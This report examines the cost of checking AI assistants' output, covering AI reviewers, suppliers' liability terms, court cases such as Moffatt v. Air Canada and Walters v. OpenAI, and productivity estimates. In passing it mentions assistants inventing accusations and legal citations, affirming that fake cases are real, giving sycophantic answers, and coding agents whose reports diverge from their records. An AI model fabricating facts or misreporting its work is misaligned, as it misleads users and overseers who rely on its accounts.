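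Readers also have to understand the work, which takes time even when every proof is correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects new and sometimes practical uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in the papers. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson notes that the group does not represent the whole field, and unlike a court or a colleague, most mathematicians can ignore a manuscript that doesn't interest them.

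### AI systems as checkers

The proof checker Lean applies fixed rules, so it does not repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote a proof. Most work has no such checker, and firms increasingly use a second AI model to review the first one's output. In Catalini and colleagues' theory, AI review becomes cheaper than human verification as computing power grows, so firms switch to it.

Catalini and colleagues warn that a model and its checker may share blind spots. If both learned from the same material, the checker may accept plausible claims that the model invented. Their theory includes a large penalty for this, but they assume its size rather than measure it. The same danger can arise in mathematics when an AI model writes both the formal statement and the proof, because it may misstate the problem and then correctly prove the wrong thing.

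A second check adds less when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose one AI check catches 80% of errors. Adding an equally good check that fails independently cuts the share missed from 20% to 4%, but adding one that misses exactly the same errors leaves it at 20%. In the original example, where 30% of outputs contain errors, the average loss would be 2.4 minutes with the independent check and 12 minutes with the other. Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between.

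A checker can be useful even if it shares many weaknesses with the model it checks. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its own work carefully before submitting it, including by converting documents to images and looking at them. This eliminated black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

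AI can also come fairly close to experts in judging quality. An automated grader for the GDPval tasks agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. FaithDetector did well on the narrower job of comparing coding agents' reports with their records.

Whether AI review is worth using depends on what it replaces. Suppose it takes one minute of the user's time in the original example. If the user would otherwise not check, the review is worth that minute as long as it catches more than about 2% of errors, so even a poor AI reviewer is worth using. False alarms would raise that threshold, but probably not by enough to matter.

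If the AI review replaces the 15-minute human check, it has to catch just over half of the errors to keep the total at 41.6 minutes. But the user's share would drop from 29.6 minutes to about 12, while the average loss to everyone else would rise from 12 minutes to about 30. A company that recorded only its own employees' time would count the change as a large saving.

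## Who is held responsible for errors nobody caught

When nobody catches an error, the loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a contract, an employer or a court shifts it to someone else. The companies that supply AI assistants try to settle who bears the loss through the terms that users accept before they start.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and suitability before using or sharing it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on anything Claude writes or does without independently confirming its accuracy. Microsoft (2025) asks users of its consumer assistant, Copilot, to check its responses before making decisions or acting.

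OpenAI and Anthropic also limit what they will pay if a user misses something:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the company won't cover | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Direct and indirect losses |
| Limit on its total liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

For someone paying $20 a month, the liability limit would be $240 with OpenAI and $120 with Anthropic. The 10,000-minute loss in the earlier cost example would be worth $5,000 at $30 an hour. Users could recover less than these limits, and Anthropic's matters mainly where the law prevents the company from excluding liability altogether. Both companies acknowledge that some places restrict such clauses, and OpenAI has separate terms for users in Europe.

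Microsoft's terms that took effect in October 2025 went further, describing Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft has confirmed the wording needs updating. Those terms do not generally cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for its office software.

Anthropic and Microsoft also make users responsible for whatever the assistant does on their behalf. This is a heavier duty than checking an answer, because an agent may delete a file or send an email before anyone can check it.

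Business customers also have to check the output. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make them "solely responsible" for evaluating it, and its *Service Terms* tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare that they should always verify the information it provides.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as they stood in November 2025. None of the terms gave any assurance of accuracy. All six made users liable for the outputs, including when a third party complained, and no supplier accepted liability.

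Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable. The company chooses the training data, the model and the hidden instructions that accompany each request, while a user who gets a bad output can only reword the request and try again. They argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, where the test is whether a contract creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The argument is strongest for outputs that break a rule as soon as they appear, such as illegal content. A user can't prevent a false answer either, but can often decide not to act on it if they can tell it is false.

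### An airline pays for its chatbot's mistake

Terms of use bind only the people who accept them, and people harmed by an assistant's errors often haven't accepted any. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travelers could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt phoned the airline to ask how big the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the representative mentioned this rule. Moffatt then bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

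In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim mostly in Moffatt's favor. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The correct information was one click away, but the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another.

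Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Based on the fares itemized in the decision, the damages should have been C$670.88, but the decision contains two C$10 addition errors.

A better-prepared company might have won. Air Canada relied partly on its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms, so the decision doesn't show whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The ruling concerns the company that offered the chatbot to customers, not the company that built it.

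### A false accusation and a reader who checked

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the company that built ChatGPT, for defamation. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that accused Walters of embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

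In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and he had seen repeated warnings. In its account of the ruling, the US think tank AEI quotes OpenAI's terms, which require users to evaluate output for accuracy.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a product the company knew would invent things. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output, however much care it took. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. The third ground was that Walters had no damages to recover, and he admitted that the output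 had done him no actual harm.

The accusation did Walters no harm largely because Riehl checked it. Checking took Riehl up to an hour and a half, and nothing in the ruling compensates him for that time. If a reader had believed the accusation and published it, Walters would have had a much stronger claim for harm, though perhaps against that reader.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman says he thinks the case was too weak for us to learn much from it. He notes that if warnings alone are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing more such claims. He also points out that measuring care by industry practice, as a court might, favors OpenAI because OpenAI largely sets that practice.

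In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that warnings will keep protecting AI companies from defamation claims. As people trust AI more, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable user would not have believed what it said. An English court might have rejected Walters's claim for a different reason, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the only person who read the accusation did not believe it.

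Two later cases involve Google. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a Munich court had treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as the company's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026). In the United States, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a case brought by the activist Robby Starbuck. That ruling does not establish that Google is liable.

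### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have held professionals responsible for passing on an assistant's errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty after filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The judge, Kevin Castel, saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted the lawyers in this case for standing by the invented decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

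The $5,000 went to the court, so it did not repay the opposing lawyers for the time they had spent looking for the cases. The Massachusetts order described earlier does more to shift the cost of checking onto the person who skipped it, because it makes an attorney pay the other side's costs, but it was possible only because someone caught the citations.

A warning that outputs may be false can therefore protect the AI company and count against the user. Riehl's knowledge of ChatGPT's faults helped OpenAI, while a lawyer who knows about them has less excuse for filing ChatGPT's output without checking it.

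These cases come from different countries and areas of law, but they roughly follow one pattern. Air Canada, Google in the Munich case and the lawyers all gave false statements to people who had some reason to trust them, while OpenAI gave one to a single user who had good reason not to trust it. The pattern may not last, because courts have decided few such cases and Google is contesting the Munich ruling.

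### What the EU's new rules leave out

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, which Walters failed to prove. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a $100 limit in the terms of use would not affect such a claim.

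The directive covers only these kinds of loss, however:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, except data that people use for work

Lost working time is not on the list, and under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss does not create liability by itself. Someone injured by a defective product can claim lost earnings, because those follow from the injury. But an employee who loses a week to a coding agent's false report can't claim for that week under the directive, and neither can the employer, since only individuals can claim.

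If a defective agent wiped someone's family photographs, the agent's manufacturer could be liable. If it wiped a firm's customer records, the firm would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. A tenant who ends a lease because an assistant wrongly said it was allowed, and then owes months of rent, would also have to rely on a contract or on other national law.

Claims about false answers face another difficulty because the directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". The directive does not cover the contents of an e-book, for example. Courts will have to decide whether an invented answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information. The directive may give AI companies a stronger reason to prevent dangerous errors, but it does little about the ordinary burden of checking answers and repairing mistakes.

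In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so it is a long way from becoming law. It could help people if someone else's agent damages their systems, but it would probably not help users who lose time to their own agent's mistakes, since they are not third parties.

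### Responsibility inside an employer

Most errors at work never reach a court, and employers decide who is held responsible for them. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, published in September 2026, is based on interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. All ten software engineers expressed anxiety about being accountable for work that AI had helped produce, and seven described a heavier mental workload. One of them was the engineer quoted earlier, who checks results line by line. Another said the work "would be a lot faster" if they weren't responsible for the code.

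Accountability seems to make people check, which takes up some of the time that AI saves. The study did not measure how much time checking took, or whether the extra care caught more errors. The company makes software for public health, taxation and other regulated fields, where mistakes can be serious, so engineers at a games company might worry less.

The company gave its staff responsibility without clear rules. A year after it introduced AI tools, it was still writing a full policy on their use. A manager had heard colleagues say they did nothing because they did not know what was allowed. A test manager avoided more advanced uses because she thought a tester was easier to fire than an architect. Vague rules can make people check more, but they can also put people off using a helpful tool, especially those with the least job security.

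Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, suggest a clearer rule for astronomers: whoever uses an AI tool must take full responsibility for verifying its output and may not delegate the job. They worry that checking, as invisible work, will otherwise fall to junior researchers and women, who already do most of the tasks that don't lead to promotion. The evidence they cite is about other kinds of service work, so it makes the worry plausible but doesn't show that AI checking is distributed this way.

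Their rule would stop a senior researcher from generating ten pages in a minute and leaving a student to find the mistakes. It would also give the sender a reason to generate only as much as they can check. But the person who used the tool may lack the skill to verify the result, or may be too pleased with it to check it carefully. A second reader is still useful, as long as the first has already checked the work. It is also less clear who should be responsible for checking when a manager orders staff to use a tool and expects twice the output.

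### Who is best placed to prevent an error

A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. For AI assistants, who that is depends on the error.

Users know what an answer is for. A novelist and a nurse may ask the same question about a drug dose, and only the nurse needs to check the answer against a reliable source. The AI company often can't tell which one is asking. If it had to pay for every error, it might refuse to answer either of them or charge both more. Users who expected compensation might also skip checks that take ten seconds.

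But AI companies can reduce errors for all their users at once. An improvement that saves each of a million users one minute of checking saves nearly 16,700 hours in total. Users cannot retrain a model, and many would not know how to prompt it more carefully. A company can build a standing instruction to put accuracy first into its product, like the one that sharply reduced sycophancy in tests, so that users do not each have to discover it themselves.

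Under the present terms of use, users bear much more responsibility than the companies do. Companies still have reasons to improve accuracy, since customers can leave and errors damage their reputation. But those reasons are weakest for errors that users never notice, which are also the ones users can do least about. This supports making companies pay for at least some missed errors, particularly those the companies could have prevented at reasonable cost. It makes more sense to leave users responsible for errors that depend on how they use an answer.

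### Paying only for results

A supplier can also take on some of the risk through its prices. In 2023 the software company Intercom priced Fin, its customer-service agent, at 99 cents per resolved conversation. A business did not pay this fee when Fin failed and a person had to take over, so Intercom bore part of the cost of failure. This pricing gives a supplier a direct reason to make its assistant succeed more often.

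Success is hard to define. Under Intercom's pricing, a conversation could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot might well have counted, because Moffatt got a clear answer and went on to book. Under this pricing, the airline would then have paid the supplier for that answer, in addition to the C$650.88 it later had to pay because of it.

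Payment by result works best when success is easy to verify, as when a program passes a thorough set of tests. For other work, a contract could hold back part of the fee for a few months, or make the supplier repay that part if an error came to light. The customer would still have to find the error and show that the assistant had caused it.

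## Whether productivity estimates count checking time

The time a customer spends looking for an AI assistant's mistakes appears on no invoice, and it may not appear in estimates of how much AI raises productivity either. Whether it does depends mostly on what the estimate measures:

| Kind of estimate | The user's own checking | Checking by colleagues and others |
|---|---|---|
| Trial that times a whole task | Included | Mostly left out |
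| Estimate from chat logs | Included only as far as the log reveals it | Left out |
| Survey of time saved | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| National output per hour | Included if paid | Included if paid |

METR's trials belong in the first row, so they come close to measuring net time saved for the developer. But timed trials are expensive and usually cover one kind of work. Economy-wide estimates tend to come from the other rows.

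### An estimate from 100,000 chats

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers far more kinds of work than any trial. The researchers sampled 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and had Claude guess how long a competent professional would have needed to do each task without AI and how many minutes the user spent on it with Claude. By these guesses, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

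Anthropic warns that it can't count the time people spend on a task outside the chat, including time spent validating Claude's work. The researchers tried to capture some of this time by instructing Claude to consider how long the user took to read its replies, review the output and run any code elsewhere. But Claude could see only the conversation. A user who spends an hour comparing a draft contract with the old one can leave the same transcript as a user who signs it at once.

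The researchers tested only the first of the two estimates against real times. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude's estimates of the time needed without AI had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. The developers' own estimates had a correlation of 0.50. Claude's result is respectable, since the developers knew the projects and Claude saw only a title and a description. The study reports no similar test for the minutes users spent with Claude, which would include any time spent checking.

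Some of the estimated times look very low for work that someone would have to rely on. Users finished curriculum-writing tasks in 11 minutes, for example, when Claude estimated the same tasks would take 4.5 hours by hand. Eleven minutes is enough to request a curriculum and skim it, but probably not to decide whether it suits a particular class. At the other extreme, AI saved only 20% of the time on checking diagnostic images, which Anthropic attributes to experts already doing this quickly.

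Anthropic also points out that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, from 56% down to 14% and even below zero. It suggests the difference may come from work outside the chat or from the trials' use of older models.

### How 20 minutes of checking changes the growth figure

To get from single tasks to the US economy, Anthropic gave each kind of task a gain equal to:

ln(time without AI / time with AI)

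Anthropic then weighted each task's gain by the share of an occupation's time the task takes up and by that occupation's share of all US wages. It assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year for ten years, which would roughly double the recent rate. The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within those ten years and that the models never improve. Anthropic presents it as an exercise, not a forecast.

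Leaving out checking time can inflate this figure considerably. The average task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with AI, a saving of 72 minutes. If the user also spends 20 minutes (an invented number) checking the result outside the chat, the task takes 38 minutes and the saving falls by 28%, to 52 minutes.

The gain in the formula falls by much more, from ln(90/18) = 1.61 to ln(90/38) = 0.86, a drop of 46%. If every task were like this average one, the growth figure would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.0. The formula depends on how many times faster the work gets done, and once AI has cut a task to 18 minutes, adding 20 minutes of checking more than doubles the total time.

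Even so, the user would finish in less than half the original time, and checking would have to add 72 minutes to cancel the saving. The correction should be smaller if Claude's guess of 18 minutes already allows for some checking, or if some of the 20 minutes is rereading that a professional would do anyway.

### Why failure rates are a different correction

Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, in the fourth report of its Economic Index. It used new data from a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records of API traffic, in which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic acknowledges the criticism that raw speed-ups overstate the benefit if workers have to validate the output. To see how much this matters, the researchers multiplied each task's gain by the share of attempts in which Claude appeared to succeed. The growth figure fell from 1.8 points to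 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for API traffic. Anthropic describes this as roughly halving the gains, although the Claude.ai figure fell by a third.

A failure rate does not measure checking time. This method would make no correction for an assistant that never failed, yet users might still check everything it produced because they couldn't know that it never failed. The correction would be large for an assistant whose failures were all obvious, such as programs that don't start, even though users could spot each failure in seconds.

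The method also ignores the time lost to failed attempts. It gives them a gain of zero, as if the user had done the task by hand from the start. Anthropic's defense is that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task that it does well. That is reasonable for users who know in advance where the assistant will fail. Users who don't know will lose time on failed attempts, and a productivity estimate should include that time in their average time per task.

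The table below applies these assumptions to the 90-minute task. In the cases that include failures, one attempt in three fails, roughly the rate on Claude.ai. The growth figures again treat every task like the average one.

| Assumption | Average minutes with AI | Implied extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, no extra checking | 18 | 1.8 points |
| Anthropic's correction for failures | 42 | 1.2 points |
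| 20 minutes of extra checking, no failures | 38 | 1.0 point |
| Unpredictable failures, then redone by hand | 48 | 0.7 points |
| Unpredictable failures and 20 minutes of extra checking | 68 | 0.3 points |

The table shows that correcting for failures still leaves most of the effect of checking time uncounted. The last row is not a forecast, because people would probably stop using AI for a task if it helped them so little, and a user can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

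The success rate is uncertain too, because Claude judges success by reading the conversation. If a user leaves satisfied and finds a mistake the next day, the attempt can still count as a success. The rate also depends partly on the user, since Anthropic (2026) later found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses.

The January report also considers jobs in which doing one task faster helps little until someone has done the slower tasks that go with it. Under one such assumption, the growth figure is 0.7 to 0.9 points before the correction for failures and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. Checking could well be one of those slower tasks, although Anthropic does not model it separately.

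The choice of which rare tasks to count matters more than any of these corrections. The sample of a million conversations included many rare tasks, and the researchers left out any that made up less than 0.02% of it. They picked this cutoff because it reproduced their earlier result of 1.8 points, so the second 1.8 is not independent support for the first. Without the cutoff, the figure would have been about 5.

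### Time that a transcript does not record

METR used a similar method to study seven of its technical staff, based on 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work, and METR divided this by the time each person spent. By this estimate, the staff were between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI on these tasks.

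This method treats failure more strictly than Anthropic's revision does. It gives no credit for work the user rejected or abandoned, but still counts the time the user spent on it. However, the judge tended to assume success when a user left without complaining.

Checking time is harder to capture. METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the user typed a message in it. Suppose a programmer types a request at 10:02, reads the agent's code until 10:45 and then types an approval. Only two windows contain a message, so the method records 20 minutes instead of 43. It can also overcount, because a message that takes five seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

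METR calls the results a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became, for reasons that go beyond checking. The staff did not use Claude Code for everything, and someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is only 2.5 times as fast overall. They also used it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half of them, which accounted for nearly half of the estimated time, would not have existed without AI.

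Estimates of time saved can overstate the benefit of AI when nobody would have done the job by hand. Suppose a tool for exploring data would take ten hours to build by hand, is worth two hours of the researcher's time, and takes one hour to build with AI, including checking. The estimated saving would be nine hours, but the researcher is better off by only about one.

### Two surveys by software companies

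Surveys can cover time that logs don't record, but the answers depend on the question. Two surveys that attracted attention in 2026 came from companies that sell workplace software.

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* reports that rework offsets about 37% of the time AI saves. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, surveyed 3,200 people in November 2025. All of them used AI or were exposed to it in their daily work, and half were directors or more senior.

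The 37% compares the time people save by using AI with the time they lose to other people's AI output. Respondents estimated how much time AI saved them personally each week, and then how long they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". The figure therefore doesn't measure the time people spend fixing what AI made for them.

The hours lost do not include time spent checking one's own AI output. Workday calls the savings gross, but as it describes the question, respondents had no instruction about whether to subtract that time. An employee might report saving four hours a week and lose the average share, about an hour and a half, to colleagues' AI output. If the four hours already allow for checking her own output, she gains two and a half hours. If they don't, and that checking takes an hour, she gains only an hour and a half.

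The ratio makes more sense for a whole workforce than for one person, because it then compares what all senders gain with what all recipients lose. As with the cost of "workslop", some of that loss would have occurred without AI.

Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently achieve "net-positive outcomes" from AI. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of 37%, which leaves most of the saved time intact. The way the firm groups employees may explain the discrepancy. It sorts them by whether they save a lot of time and whether they spend a lot of time on fixes, so someone who saves seven hours a week and loses three to fixes could fall outside the successful group despite gaining four hours.

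The report gives two versions of another result. On one page, 77% of the most burdened group check AI output more rigorously than human work, but on another, 77% check it at least as rigorously. The second version could include many people who do no extra checking.

### Eleven hours saved and 6.4 spent

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, report a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week "through automation alone". They also spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable:

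- 2.3 hours giving it context, such as which file is current
- 2.2 hours supervising its output
- 1.7 hours debugging
- 0.2 hours on other work, such as cleaning up and switching between tools

Checking and repair in the usual sense are the second and third items, 3.9 hours in total. Most of the rest is prompting.

Glean, the software company that runs the institute behind the survey, writes in *The hidden work of making AI usable* that more than half of the 11 hours "comes back in another form". This treats the 11 hours as a gross figure and leaves a net saving of 4.6 hours. But neither that article nor Glean's press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), gives the wording of the survey question, and the actual saving depends heavily on what respondents had already subtracted.

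The 6.4 hours are 37% of the time people spend with AI, so that time must come to about 17 hours a week. Of this, about 6 hours go on producing work and nearly 5 on learning the tools and building agents. The possible readings are far apart:

| What the 11 hours already allow for | Net saving a week |
|---|---|
| All the time spent with AI | 11 hours |
| Everything except the 6.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
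| Only the time spent producing work | About zero |
| None of the time spent with AI | A loss of about 6 hours |

The last reading is implausible, because 75% of respondents said that AI made them more productive. A simpler possibility is that the 11 hours was converted from an estimate of output. The same workers said that AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the figure was calculated this way, respondents may never have estimated how much time they saved.

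Not all of the 6.4 hours are a loss, either. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on this kind of effort, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. Some workers may get more from AI because they supervise it properly. 39% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, which lowers the total hours but leaves any errors for somebody else to deal with.

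The two surveys also give different estimates of how long people spend cleaning up after colleagues. Workday estimates that a "highly engaged" employee spends a week and a half each year fixing AI output, or a little over an hour a week. In the Glean survey, cleaning up and switching tools together take about 12 minutes a week. The surveys covered different people and defined the work differently, but a gap this wide suggests that neither number is reliable.

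Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Workday's customers are employers, and it advises them to update job descriptions and invest in training. Glean sells tools that connect AI assistants to a company's own information, and it blames much of the lost time on assistants that lack this information. Academics from several universities worked on the Glean study, which lends it some credibility, but the estimates still come from workers themselves.

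### Asking about the whole week

A better question is how many more hours people would have needed to do the same week's work without AI. In a November 2024 US survey, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked this of people who used generative AI at work. The answers averaged 5.4% of working time, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

This wording comes close to measuring net time saved, because the hours a person worked already include any time they spent fixing AI output. But it misses the burden on others, because the question went only to people who used AI. A colleague who spent the week repairing AI-written reports without using AI could not report the lost time.

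The savings in this survey are a fifth of the 11 hours Glean reported. Better models and heavier use a year later may explain part of the difference, and Glean surveyed only people who work mainly on computers. The wording of the survey questions probably explains some of it too.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and found that users saved a similarly small share of their time, about 3% on average. About 8% of workers, including some who did not use chatbots themselves, said the tools had created new tasks for them. Teachers, for instance, had to look for homework that students had written with ChatGPT. A question about users' time savings would not capture this work.

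Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the survey to official records and found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours by 2024. The saved time may still have been real, because people could have produced more in the same hours or worked at an easier pace. The Danish and US surveys both predate the coding agents that spread in 2025, so they are weak evidence of the size of the savings in late 2026.

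METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tested how much the wording of questions affected their answers. One question asked how much faster AI made their tasks, and the median answer was 3 times. Three other questions asked how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One of these asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

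The questions about value come closer to measuring net time saved, because a month's work includes whatever checking the respondent did. Quick jobs that were hardly worth doing also add little to the resulting estimates. But the questions are hard to answer. Two of them should have given nearly the same results, and METR was surprised that they did not.

People may also have overstated the value. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It found public examples of work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in its first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They might have been better calibrated or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

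### What national statistics include

Statisticians calculate labor productivity by dividing the inflation-adjusted value of output by the hours worked to produce it. Those hours include paid checking, whoever does it. Suppose a firm's staff write 100 reports in 400 hours. With AI they write them in 300, but their colleagues spend an extra 60 hours checking them. A survey of the writers would find that AI had saved a quarter of their time. The national figures would include all 360 hours, so they would show a saving of 10%. The same applies if a client's employees do the extra 60 hours of checking, as long as they work in the same country.

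National figures include the time spent checking AI output, which most trials and surveys leave out. If AI only moved work from writers to reviewers, output per hour would not rise.

Productivity statistics don't include unpaid time, however, such as the evening a tenant spends checking an assistant's advice about a lease or the hours a volunteer spends reviewing strangers' code. They also largely omit the benefits of free AI services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the annual consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning what it is worth to users beyond what they pay for it, at $172 billion by early 2026. Most of that surplus never enters national output.

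Missed errors can distort measured output. A faulty report counts as output when a client pays for it, and statisticians may never learn that it was worth less than the price. Fixing the damage from an error can even add to measured output. If a tenant acts on bad advice and hires a lawyer to sort out the result, the lawyer's fee counts as output even though the tenant is worse off.

National figures also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes productivity. US output per hour has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, according to Anthropic. A rise in that rate would be consistent with large net savings from AI, but could also come from a recovery in demand or new machinery. The figures include paid checking time but don't measure it separately.

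### Errors in the other direction

Leaving out checking time makes AI look more useful than it is, but other omissions make it look less useful. Studies that record only time leave out improvements in the work, such as more thorough tests. An assistant that finds a mistake in a human draft also reduces the checking someone else has to do, and a study that counts only the hours spent correcting AI leaves out this benefit.

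Productivity estimates can easily undercount newly feasible work as well as overcount it. In the Glean survey by Hinds and colleagues, 63% of workers said AI let them do things they could not do before. The data tool that took one hour instead of ten was worth only two hours to its owner, but some new work must be worth far more than the time it takes. A trial that fixes the list of tasks in advance, as METR's did, may leave such work out. Having developers do one task at a time may also understate the benefit for people who run several agents at once. In METR's transcripts, the person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average.

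Most of these estimates describe models that newer ones have already replaced. Anthropic's growth figures hold AI at its late-2025 level for ten years, although the company expects rapid improvement. More reliable assistants could make some checks unnecessary. In the 90-minute example with 20 minutes of extra checking, halving the 18 minutes spent in the chat would raise the implied growth from about 1.0 point a year to 1.3. Cutting the checking to 5 minutes instead would raise it to 1.5, if the user missed no more errors than before.
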